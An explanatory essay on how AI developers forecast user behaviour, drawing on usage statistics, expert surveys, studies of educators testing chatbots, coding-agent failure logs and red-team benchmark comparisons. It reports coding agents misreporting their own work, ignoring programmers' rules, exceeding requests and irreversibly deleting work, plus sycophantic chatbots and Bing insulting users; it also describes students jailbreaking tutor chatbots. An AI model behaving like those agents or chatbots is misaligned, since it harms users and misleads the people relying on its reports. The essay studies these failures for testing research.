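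An expert's predictions can also all be too high and still be in the right order. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* distinguishes accuracy about the level (calibration) from accuracy about the order (resolution), in experiments where people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. The Freiburg trainees' estimates were too high, whereas the American high-school teachers got the order wrong. A developer whose estimates are too high would underestimate how often users fail, while one who gets the order wrong would lead the team to fix the wrong problem first.

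### Experts on flattery

Very few studies have recorded experts' predictions about people using AI and then checked them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did so for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Many people fear that a sycophantic chatbot will push users further in the direction they already lean.

In the experiment, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much to invest in the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning and then, for some of the decisions, chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding. Most of the considerations the chatbot raised (62%) supported what the person was already inclined to do.

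Without a chat, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to a flattering chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann then told them to assume that it was, and 82.3% predicted that the chats would push people's decisions further apart. Only 10.0% expected the decisions to converge by as much as they did. Computer scientists gave the wrong answer about as often as economists, and senior researchers about as often as junior ones.

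The experts knew that chatbots flatter people. If they had assumed that users knew this too, they would have expected users to allow for the flattery and had less reason to predict that it would drive people apart. Most of them predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users do allow for flattery on average and learn useful information from the rest of what the chatbot tells them. Consistent with this, the decisions of people who used AI at least once a week converged more than those of people who used it less. If this explanation is right, the experts underestimated what users knew, whereas the curse of knowledge would have led them to overestimate it.

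The experts were right about part of the mechanism. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more supportive, the convergence almost disappeared, so flattery does push people apart. Most experts seem to have missed that the information in the chat could outweigh this effect. Nearly three-quarters of the experts who did predict convergence thought that more flattery would backfire and bring people closer together, which it did not. Only 2.4% of all respondents predicted both that the chats would narrow the gap and that flattery would work against this.

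This result shows that forecasting users is hard, but without non-experts' predictions for comparison, it doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at it. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have exaggerated the error by asking about sycophancy first, which drew attention to it. The respondents were also researchers from academic mailing lists. Developers who read users' complaints every week might have predicted better, or might have been even more worried about flattery.

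In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better alone than the people who consulted them. The experiment did not score anyone's forecast, so it also can't show that expertise makes people worse at predicting users.

### What AI experts thought their colleagues would answer

In a survey reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), AI experts underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with them. People who tend to see their own views as common might be expected to make the opposite error. The survey asked 67 experts how likely it was that someone would create a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, by 2040. It also asked them to guess the median answer of the other experts in their own field. Participants' pay depended partly on how accurate these guesses were.

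| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts guessed 18 points too low, a statistically significant difference. They thought their colleagues were considerably more sceptical about digital minds than those colleagues were. Caviola and Saad suggest that the participants may have thought they had special insight or that other people were generally too cautious. Professional pressure could also keep experts from talking openly about digital minds, so that fewer seem to take the idea seriously than actually do. Or the survey may have attracted people who took the idea unusually seriously, and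 the participants may not have allowed for that.

Respondents may simply have guessed "about a third" without thinking much about their colleagues. In the table, four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. A guess of about a third was too low for the AI experts and too high for the forecasters. The forecasters, whose job is prediction, missed their own group's median by 15 points, though with only seven of them this could easily be chance.

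The AI experts' low guess also doesn't rule out the false consensus effect. Like some of the Stanford students, they could have guessed too low and still leaned towards their own views. To find out, we would need to compare each expert's guess with their own answer, which we can't do with group averages.

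## How do the people who build AI models differ from the people who use them?

Judging users by yourself produces a wrong forecast only where you and the users differ. The formula that Camerer and colleagues used for the curse of knowledge also gives the size of this error, if we replace what people know with what they do. Suppose a forecaster gives weight w to what staff do and the rest of the weight to accurate information about users. Then

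error = w × (share of staff who do something − share of users who do it)

If w is 0.3, and 90% of a health team would list all their medicines but only 40% of users would, the team will overestimate the share of users who do so by 15 points. If the team members are exactly as likely as users to upload a blood test, their forecast of uploads will be right however much they project. AI companies publish detailed figures about their users but much less about their staff, so part of the comparison has to be indirect.

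### What people ask ChatGPT for

In October 2026 OpenAI released a new version of its Signals data, with a larger sample of a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 spreadsheets and finds large changes in what people ask and who is asking.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
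|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From people aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From people aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| From people with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Looking things up accounts for about another fifth of messages, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

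In mid-2024, about half of the messages concerned work and more than one in eight asked for technical help. An engineer who assumed that users were engineers too would have been wrong then, but would be more wrong today, when only about one in 22 messages asks for technical help. The earliest users were even more like the people who built the product. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that around 80% of them had typically masculine first names.

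These changes make it harder to tell why a forecast is wrong. A developer who still pictures the users of 2024 may be relying on figures that were once accurate, and would need newer data more than a warning about assuming that users are like developers.

Older figures for ChatGPT are still cited. In 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put non-work use at about 70%. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* gives a more exact 73% for June 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. The underlying paper by Chatterji and colleagues put programming at 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9%. Still, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had not fully recognised how people were using ChatGPT for personal advice.

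OpenAI has restated its ChatGPT usage figures for earlier months, and in the new series the non-work share had risen from 48.4% to 67.8% by September 2026. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) warns that the new series does not line up exactly with the old one, so comparing the September figure with the old series does not necessarily show that people have gone back to using ChatGPT for work.

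The figures cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but not enterprise accounts or Codex, whose users probably work most like developers. Some of the fall in programming may be due to programmers moving to Codex. Signals therefore probably overstates how much OpenAI's staff differ from its customers as a whole, though it may describe users of the ordinary chatbot well. About three-quarters of messages on the Free plan are unrelated to work.

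Even at work, most people don't use ChatGPT as an engineer would. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes a scheme for sorting work messages into 165 activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions accounts for 21.6% of these messages in the United States, and computer tasks for 6.7%. The figure for decisions may be too high. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat-log measures with a national survey and found that the logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations.

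Users are also spread around the world. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Their habits differ by country. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), images and other media made up 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The share of messages sent by people over 35 grew in nearly every country, and in France and Czechia it rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

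### Why Claude's users give a different picture

Anthropic's model Claude has a more technical user base. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations are personal. About a sixth of conversations produce code or other technical work.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Roughly 30% had computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic cautions that the respondents do not represent the general population. Some users are more willing than others to answer a survey, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. But the occupational figure is probably close to correct for Claude's users as a whole, because computer and mathematical work makes up a similar share of Claude's use.

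Part of the contrast with ChatGPT comes from how the companies count usage. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 exchanges in Claude's chat, so it would count 13 times in OpenAI's message-based data and once in Anthropic's. OpenAI's non-work share also includes schoolwork, which Anthropic counts separately from personal use.

Figures from a single company can be just as hard to compare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of Claude's use in February 2026, about twice the share of conversations that produced code or technical work in the June report. The first figure describes what people were working on, while the second describes what they got from the conversation. Someone who asks why a program crashes, for example, may get only an explanation. People were also moving their coding from the chat to Claude Code, Anthropic's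 coding agent.

Claude's user base may be changing as ChatGPT's did. In the February data, Anthropic found an increase in personal questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. It interprets this as an ordinary adoption curve, in which early users favour a few valuable tasks such as coding and later users bring all kinds of tasks.

How closely users resemble developers may depend on where they live. In 2025 Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, while people in India used it 0.27 times as much and people in Nigeria 0.2 times. But coding tended to make up a larger share of use in countries where Claude use per person was lower. A typical Claude user in Lagos could therefore make requests more like those of an engineer in San Francisco than a typical user in Toronto would.

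An engineer's own habits are therefore a much better guide to how people will use some products than others. People who use Claude Code are much like the engineer's colleagues, while people on ChatGPT's Free plan mostly want advice, information and help with writing, and seldom write code.

### Who works at an AI company?

Signals groups ChatGPT's users by age, country and the typical gender of their first names, but has no separate figures for OpenAI's employees. Anthropic's June report likewise describes Claude's users, not Anthropic's staff. We can't learn from either data set how old the staff are, where they grew up, or how many hours a week they spend chatting with a model.

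Employees of AI companies probably differ from users in age, since hardly any can be under 18 and few are likely to be over 65. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and The Nightly reports that the AI industry is even more male than the rest of the technology industry. AI companies employ salespeople and lawyers as well as engineers. The people who write the tests are a smaller group, and could differ from their colleagues as much as the two doctors on the health team differ from the other four members.

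How staff use AI is better documented. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This figure counts only agents that people use interactively. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Junior technical staff have also made up a smaller share of the company's hires. If that continues, fewer people on a team will remember what it was like to be new to the work.

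Few other workplaces are like this. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports polling in which 28% of US employees used AI at least once a week. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week. But these polls include people who never use chatbots, and developers need to predict the behavior of people who do.

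*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares survey answers from Anthropic's staff and the public. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 American adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The last row of the table also comes from this summary.

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
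| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28%, among workers |

Both groups may be right about themselves. Much of the work at Anthropic is programming, which AI does well, and the staff have thoroughly reorganised their work around AI. People who expect a lot from AI are presumably also more likely to apply to work there. A false consensus effect would show up only in the staff's predictions of how the public would answer, so none of these differences is an example of one.

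According to the Korean summary, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. Sacher and colleagues report that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

We would see that second pattern if people were generalising from their own jobs. It could also have a simpler cause, because someone who expects fast progress in AI has reason to predict both things. If people do generalise, the staff give their own experience about as much weight as everyone else does, and reach a more extreme forecast only because their experience is more extreme. In the formula, w is the same for both groups and only the difference in brackets changes. Developers could therefore make much larger errors about the public without relying on their own experience any more than other people do.

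Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, an older survey, covers AI experts in general instead of one company's staff. It surveyed 5,410 members of the public in August 2024 and found that they and the experts differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

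### Which differences could distort a forecast?

Nobody knows the value of w, the weight AI developers give their own experience when they predict other people's, but assuming it is 0.3 shows which differences would matter most. Anthropic's staff would guess that 36% of people who use AI at work finish a task in a quarter of the time, when the actual figure is 26%. The relative error is larger for a rare habit. If half of an engineer's own messages to ChatGPT concerned programming, maths or data, the engineer would predict a share of about 18% for all users, when the actual share is 4.6%. A team that divided up its test prompts according to that prediction would write about four times as many technical ones as it should.

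The way staff use AI could also distort their predictions of how often a model fails. In Anthropic's June data, Opus, the company's most capable family of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in the chat and in Cowork, its agent for office work. An employee who spends all day in Claude Code may get used to a stronger model than most people in the chat use, and expect too few mistakes. Practice could add to this error. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Most staff passed that stage long ago and may have forgotten which requests a beginner would not think to make.

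Developers and users differ greatly in language and country, but these differences need not lead to large errors, because a company with usage logs can count its Spanish speakers. In the formula, w can be close to zero for anything staff can look up. Staff are more likely to rely on their own experience for things that are hard to count. The health team could easily find out how many questions come from Brazil, but would have more trouble finding out what people there expect the chatbot to know about Brazilian hospitals.

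The shortage of women in AI may matter less than one would expect, at least for how people divide work between themselves and the model. Anthropic compared men and women in similar occupations and found that women's share of sessions using Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower, and that they handed over whole tasks 7.3 points less often. An all-male team would therefore differ from a half-female user base by only three or four points on either measure. The difference may well be larger for the subjects people ask about.

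Some apparent differences between staff and users may be differences between workdays and weekends. On weekends, Claude's users turn from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice, and requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m. An employee who tries out a new model at work will probably give it a work task. The same person might ask very different questions at home on a Saturday night, and those would be a better guide to what other people ask.

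Staff should be a fair guide where the survey found agreement, such as on the general capabilities of current models. They probably also know what programmers want from a coding assistant. But even with coding, they are likely to overestimate how much work customers will hand over at once, because few customers have agents that work six hours for every hour they work themselves.

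## Do testers try what users later do?

Developers who test a product the way they would use it themselves should miss the things that only other people do with it. To check this, a researcher has to compare what the makers typed before the release with what users typed afterwards. AI companies could do this for their own models, but the fullest published comparison covers college educators who built small chatbots. The educators had tried nearly all the ordinary uses that later appeared, but only about a quarter of the adversarial ones, such as getting the chatbot to do a student's homework.

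### Educators who built their own chatbots

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 educators in higher education who took an online course about AI. Each built at least one chatbot on Playlab, a website where people create chatbots by writing instructions in plain language. They made 214 chatbots, including tutors and guides to course rules. Releasing them was optional, and 36 reached students, instructors or staff.

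Playlab stored every conversation. The educators had 713 conversations with their own chatbots, others on the course had 125 with those chatbots, and users had 902 with the 36 that were released. These conversations contain 17,407 messages from February 2025 to July 2026.

To compare the two sides, Xiao and colleagues labelled each message to a chatbot as desired use, adversarial use or something else. They divided the adversarial messages by intent: seeking answers, having the chatbot ghostwrite an assignment, probing its limits, trying to make it drop its rules (jailbreaking), and evading detection. Two researchers first labelled a tenth of the material separately. Their agreement on messages, measured by kappa, was 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled everything, and a researcher checked a tenth of its work, with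 a kappa of 0.71. That is good enough for broad patterns, but where the counts are small, a few wrong labels could change a result.

The researchers then counted pairs of one chatbot and one intent. If students ask a physics tutor for answers forty times, that counts as one pair, and the builder gets credit for testing it by asking for answers once. The study therefore measures whether builders thought to try something at all, not whether they predicted how common it would be.

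Builders had already tried 91% of the desired-use pairs. Users also produced 23 adversarial pairs across 14 chatbots, and builders had tried 6 of them (26%). In four of the six, builders probed the chatbot's limits, and in the other two they asked for answers. So no builder had tried ghostwriting, jailbreaking or evading detection on a chatbot where users later did.

With only 23 pairs, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 13% to 46% if the pairs were independent, and the range is wider because several pairs come from the same chatbot. The gap is still large, but the 91% is less impressive than it looks because it is hard to try out a physics tutor without asking it about physics.

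### A rule that few builders tried to break

"Answer dumping", where a chatbot gives the answer directly, made up 38% of the failures in users' conversations but only 4% in the builders' own. Of the answer-dumping failures in users' conversations, 92% came from chatbots instructed not to give direct answers. Yet builders had tried asking for answers on only 2 of the 8 chatbots where users later did.

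Most of these builders evidently expected students to ask for answers, since they wrote a rule against giving them, but they didn't check whether the rule worked. The 92% may partly result from how the researchers defined a failure. They judged replies against each chatbot's instructions, so a chatbot without such a rule was unlikely to be counted as failing when it gave answers.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that educators who test their own chatbot naturally play the cooperative student they teach for. They would then be failing to imagine other kinds of student, but not necessarily projecting, because the cooperative student may be nothing like them. The researchers didn't ask the educators how they would use the chatbots themselves, so the study can't distinguish projection from this failure of imagination. It also can't rule out a lack of time. The median educator had three test conversations,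 and for 61% of the tested chatbots all the testing took place on a single day. An educator who has time for only three conversations will probably use them to check whether the chatbot works.

More testing did not predict fewer failures. Across the 36 released chatbots, the correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05. With so few chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so testing may have helped somewhat. Educators may also have tested a chatbot more when it was working badly, which would hide any benefit. Xiao and colleagues think the educators tested enough but on the wrong things. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it.

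The educators are only a rough stand-in for AI developers. They had no red team and no records from an earlier version, and they were writing instructions for someone else's model. A company's testers have far more time and are paid to think of attacks, so I would not expect them to miss 74% of adversarial uses. But the educators' job was easier in one way, because lecturers have met plenty of students who want the answers, whereas an engineer may never have met anyone like most of a chatbot's users.

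### Programmers and their coding agents

If tests were unrealistic mainly because developers differ from users, tests of coding agents should be fairly realistic, because the people who use those agents are programmers too.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the first messages from 718 real coding sessions with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding tests. The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions that programmers on public projects agreed to share. The SWE-bench problems come from reports that people filed about open-source software, and the model's solutions are checked automatically to see whether the code works.

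In 88% of the real requests, the programmer described the bug or the wanted feature and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of the test problems were that bare. The real requests were also mostly casual in wording (87%), while the test problems were mostly formal (94%).

Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the problems to resemble real requests. Seven models' success rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, though the models ranked near it had similar scores. Casual wording made little difference. On bug fixes, models did about 8 points better when the request stated what the program should do instead, while including steps to reproduce the bug had no measurable benefit. The 6.4-point drop may overstate the problem in practice, because a programmer who gets the wrong fix can reply with the missing detail.

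Bug reports are convenient for testing because they come with a known fix, but people write them in full because the reader may never have seen the problem. An engineer who had instead copied the way they talk to their own coding agent would probably have produced a more realistic test. False consensus therefore seems an unlikely explanation for this gap, since assuming that users write like engineers might have improved the forecast.

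The failures programmers complain about also differ from those an automatic check can detect. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes and, in a second pass, discarded nearly half because the conversation did not support them. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% to be genuine.

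| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the programmer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or its behaviour | 11.6% |
| Did more than the programmer had asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

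Checking the finished code would catch much of the faulty code but often miss broken rules, because many of the rules concern how the agent works, such as reusing an existing to-do list or not asking for confirmation. An agent could ignore both and still pass. A developer could therefore predict every request correctly and still be surprised by complaints about broken rules, if the test never measured whether the agent followed the programmer's instructions while it worked.

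In most episodes (90.5%), the only harm to the programmer was extra effort and lost trust. In 11 cases the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Only 9.3% of the episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer pushed back, and it seldom corrected itself unprompted. A test without a person in it leaves out the pushback that led to most of the visible fixes.

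Episodes per programmer message became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. But broken rules and misreported work made up a growing share of them, while the share of faulty code fell. A team that designed its tests around the failures of early 2025 would have tested for the wrong mix of failures a year later, even if it had started from perfect logs.

The study covers programmers who chose to publish their sessions, and Tang and colleagues warn that these are disproportionately early adopters. It also misses any mistake that a programmer fixed without comment. People are more likely to stay silent about a small coding error than about an agent that ignores them, so the table probably understates how common faulty code is.

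### How far are test prompts from ordinary questions?

Experts who write test questions from scratch can't draw on bug reports. Before 2026, researchers who tested chatbots' advice on digital security and privacy used common misconceptions and frequently asked questions that experts had written down. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for real questions in WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations. The researchers found 14,727 and read 450 closely, 50 from each of nine topics.

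A third of the 450 asked for general knowledge, such as what phishing is. Another 10.2% asked about the chatbot's abilities and limits in security, a subject that someone listing common misconceptions about passwords would be unlikely to include. Requests for help with attacks and other harmful or offensive requests made up 6.9%. The sample gives all nine topics equal weight, so these percentages don't show how common each kind of request is in real use. The 6.9% figure is probably too low, because the researchers had already removed conversations marked as toxic, along with many jailbreak attempts.

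Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how far two public sets of adversarial prompts are from ordinary use. Kaur compared the 520 prompts in AdvBench and the 400 in HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. One measure was based on shared words, with rare words counting more. The other used a neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.

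| Measure | Similarity among test prompts | Similarity between test prompts and real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Embeddings | 0.19 | 0.055 |

On both measures, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Part of this difference would appear with almost any specialised set of prompts, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects that few things resemble them closely. By two other distance measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so the two teams evidently had different ideas of what harmful requests look like.

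Kaur notes that red-team prompts are meant to differ from ordinary questions. The 9,089 queries mostly show ordinary use, so a test set could differ greatly from them and still closely resemble what real attackers type. Checking this would require comparing the test prompts with a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

The distance matters when a company uses a test with no failures as evidence about deployment. Suppose a model answers all 520 prompts safely. If it failed on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)⁵²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.57%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 174 prompts of the same kind.

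Even that assumes the 520 prompts are independent. Test prompts are often variations on a template, so their results may be correlated. If the prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group correlate at 0.1, the 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 274 independent ones.

The result sets no limit on how often a model fails on prompts of a different kind. A team could test the hypothetical health feature that reads only the first page of a file on 520 one-page files without a failure, and it could still fail on most of the files that patients upload. Testing more one-page files would not help. The team needs some reason to think that its files resemble the patients'. Replaying real conversations with a new model is one way to bring tests closer to actual use.

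### Grouping conversations without a list

Testers can only look for problems that somebody has thought of. Anthropic built Clio in 2024 partly to find uses and risks that its staff had not anticipated. Running it on 100,000 conversations would cost the health company about $49, according to an estimate in the *Clio* paper.

First, a language model would summarise each request without private details, for example as "help appealing an insurer's decision". A second model would turn each summary into an embedding. The k-means algorithm would then group the embeddings. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

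Next, a language model would read a sample from each group, then title and summarize the group. The hierarchy would run from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones. If enough patients wanted help with letters to insurers, those requests could form their own group even though nobody at the company had thought of them.

To check the method, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier and may move between several topics.

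When Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from 2024, web and app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Anthropic's summary of Clio also lists smaller uses that the company calls perhaps surprising, including dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints. A team of engineers might not put these uses in a test set, but they are mostly harmless.

The safety findings are more useful. For this work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. These staff found a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a red-teamer examining them one at a time would have found nothing to report. Staff also found accounts reselling access to Claude, and others using the same prompt structure for sexual role-play.

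Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. A model scored conversations for how concerning they were, and groups with higher average scores were generally flagged more often (r = 0.71). The disagreements between scores and flags revealed errors in the filters. They often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people's CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, which few testers would think to check.

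*Clio* doesn't compare its findings with a list of what Anthropic's red-teamers had already tried, so the findings provide no figure comparable to the educators' 26%. Some of them may have confirmed what the red-teamers expected.

Other researchers have since worked on Clio's privacy protections. *Urania* (2025) builds a similar hierarchy with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the results can reveal about any one person. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from a system like Clio.

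In spring 2026, Anthropic first let outside researchers use the tool, which it renamed Anthropic Insights that August. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated tasks that affected others or were hard to undo in more than half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

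The outside teams in the pilot could not read Claude's conversations to check their questions, so they practised on WildChat, a public dataset. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public dataset, has a larger share of people deliberately testing what a model can do. The security study and Kaur's comparison therefore each measure the distance to a particular group of users, and a company's own customers may be nearer or further away.

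### Comparing red-team prompts with real misuse

The best evidence about attackers is in the companies' own logs. Some categories in the outside teams' results showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, for example by seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic shared most of these, but altered or removed categories that described how people had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. The decision was reasonable, since publishing such details could help other attackers. But as a result, outsiders can compare what red-teamers and real users were trying to get, but not how they tried to get it.

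*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and AI. Most safety tests check whether a model produces harmful text or resists adversarial prompts, but the harm in these incidents came mainly from the context of use, product design, institutional practices, and deliberate misuse. A model could pass these tests and still cause serious harm if a school used it without age-appropriate settings or a company offered it as a companion to vulnerable people.

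Incident records cannot show how often any of this happens, because they leave out conversations in which nothing went wrong and harms that nobody reported. They do show that predicting use includes predicting who will be given the model and with what settings, which testing a model on its own leaves out. For example, a red-teamer might imagine a malicious user perfectly and still not predict that a school would give the model to nine-year-olds with the adult settings switched on.

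## What uses and harms have AI companies said they did not expect?

AI companies don't publish everything their staff typed before a release, so outsiders can't compare it with later use, as Xiao and colleagues did for the educators. But companies have sometimes explained afterwards what surprised them. In most of these accounts, staff seem to have based their expectations on earlier cases of misuse, the purpose of the product, or data on users. Only one executive, explaining Microsoft's surprise after it released its Bing chatbot, came close to admitting that staff had expected users to behave like them.

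### Miracle cures instead of propaganda

In June 2020, OpenAI began to let outside developers build products on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), its staff had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and worried especially about influence operations, which are secret attempts by governments or other groups to sway public opinion. They therefore designed their first rules and detection systems around the dangers they expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, then a model for writing code.

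By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than propaganda, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and other kinds were more common than it had expected. Overlooking medical spam would call for a longer list of dangers, and underestimating it would call for better estimates of prevalence, but OpenAI doesn't say which mistake it made and gives no figures.

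In response, the company built software to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and material about self-harm. It also developed new tests, because academic ones often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. For example, the academic tests used prompts that differed in style from real requests, or multiple-choice questions when users wanted the model to write something.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff expected users to behave like themselves. Staff presumably had no wish to sell fake cures or spread propaganda, so their own habits gave them no reason to expect one more than the other. Their forecast drew on past influence operations, in which people had written long misleading texts by hand. They limited the length of GPT-3's output for that reason, though a later pilot found that the limits did little to prevent misuse. Someone who studies propaganda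 for a living may also find it easier to imagine a propagandist than someone selling fake cures. That would be a bias in which examples come to mind, and it can occur even if the forecaster is nothing like the propagandist.

### Two hours with a search engine

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists the intended uses as finding and summarising search results, refining a search through conversation, and writing text such as poems and letters. The document dates from April, after the launch, so it may not describe exactly what staff had expected.

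Staff at Microsoft and OpenAI began red-teaming GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and a team of experts then attacked the Bing chatbot itself over many rounds. Other testers looked for faults without playing an attacker. Microsoft also had experts write templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and another chatbot played the user in them. This method can produce a huge number of conversations, but only of the kinds the experts thought of.

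Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* describes the first week of a limited preview in more than 169 countries. Ratings of Bing's AI answers were 71% positive, but people were also using the chat to explore the world in general and for "social entertainment", which Microsoft had not fully envisioned. A few sessions lasted two hours. After 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or slip into a tone its designers had not intended.

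In *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, a radio report for NPR, Allyn (2023) recounts that Microsoft's chatbot told one journalist that he was ugly and that people compared him to Hitler. It told another that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse.

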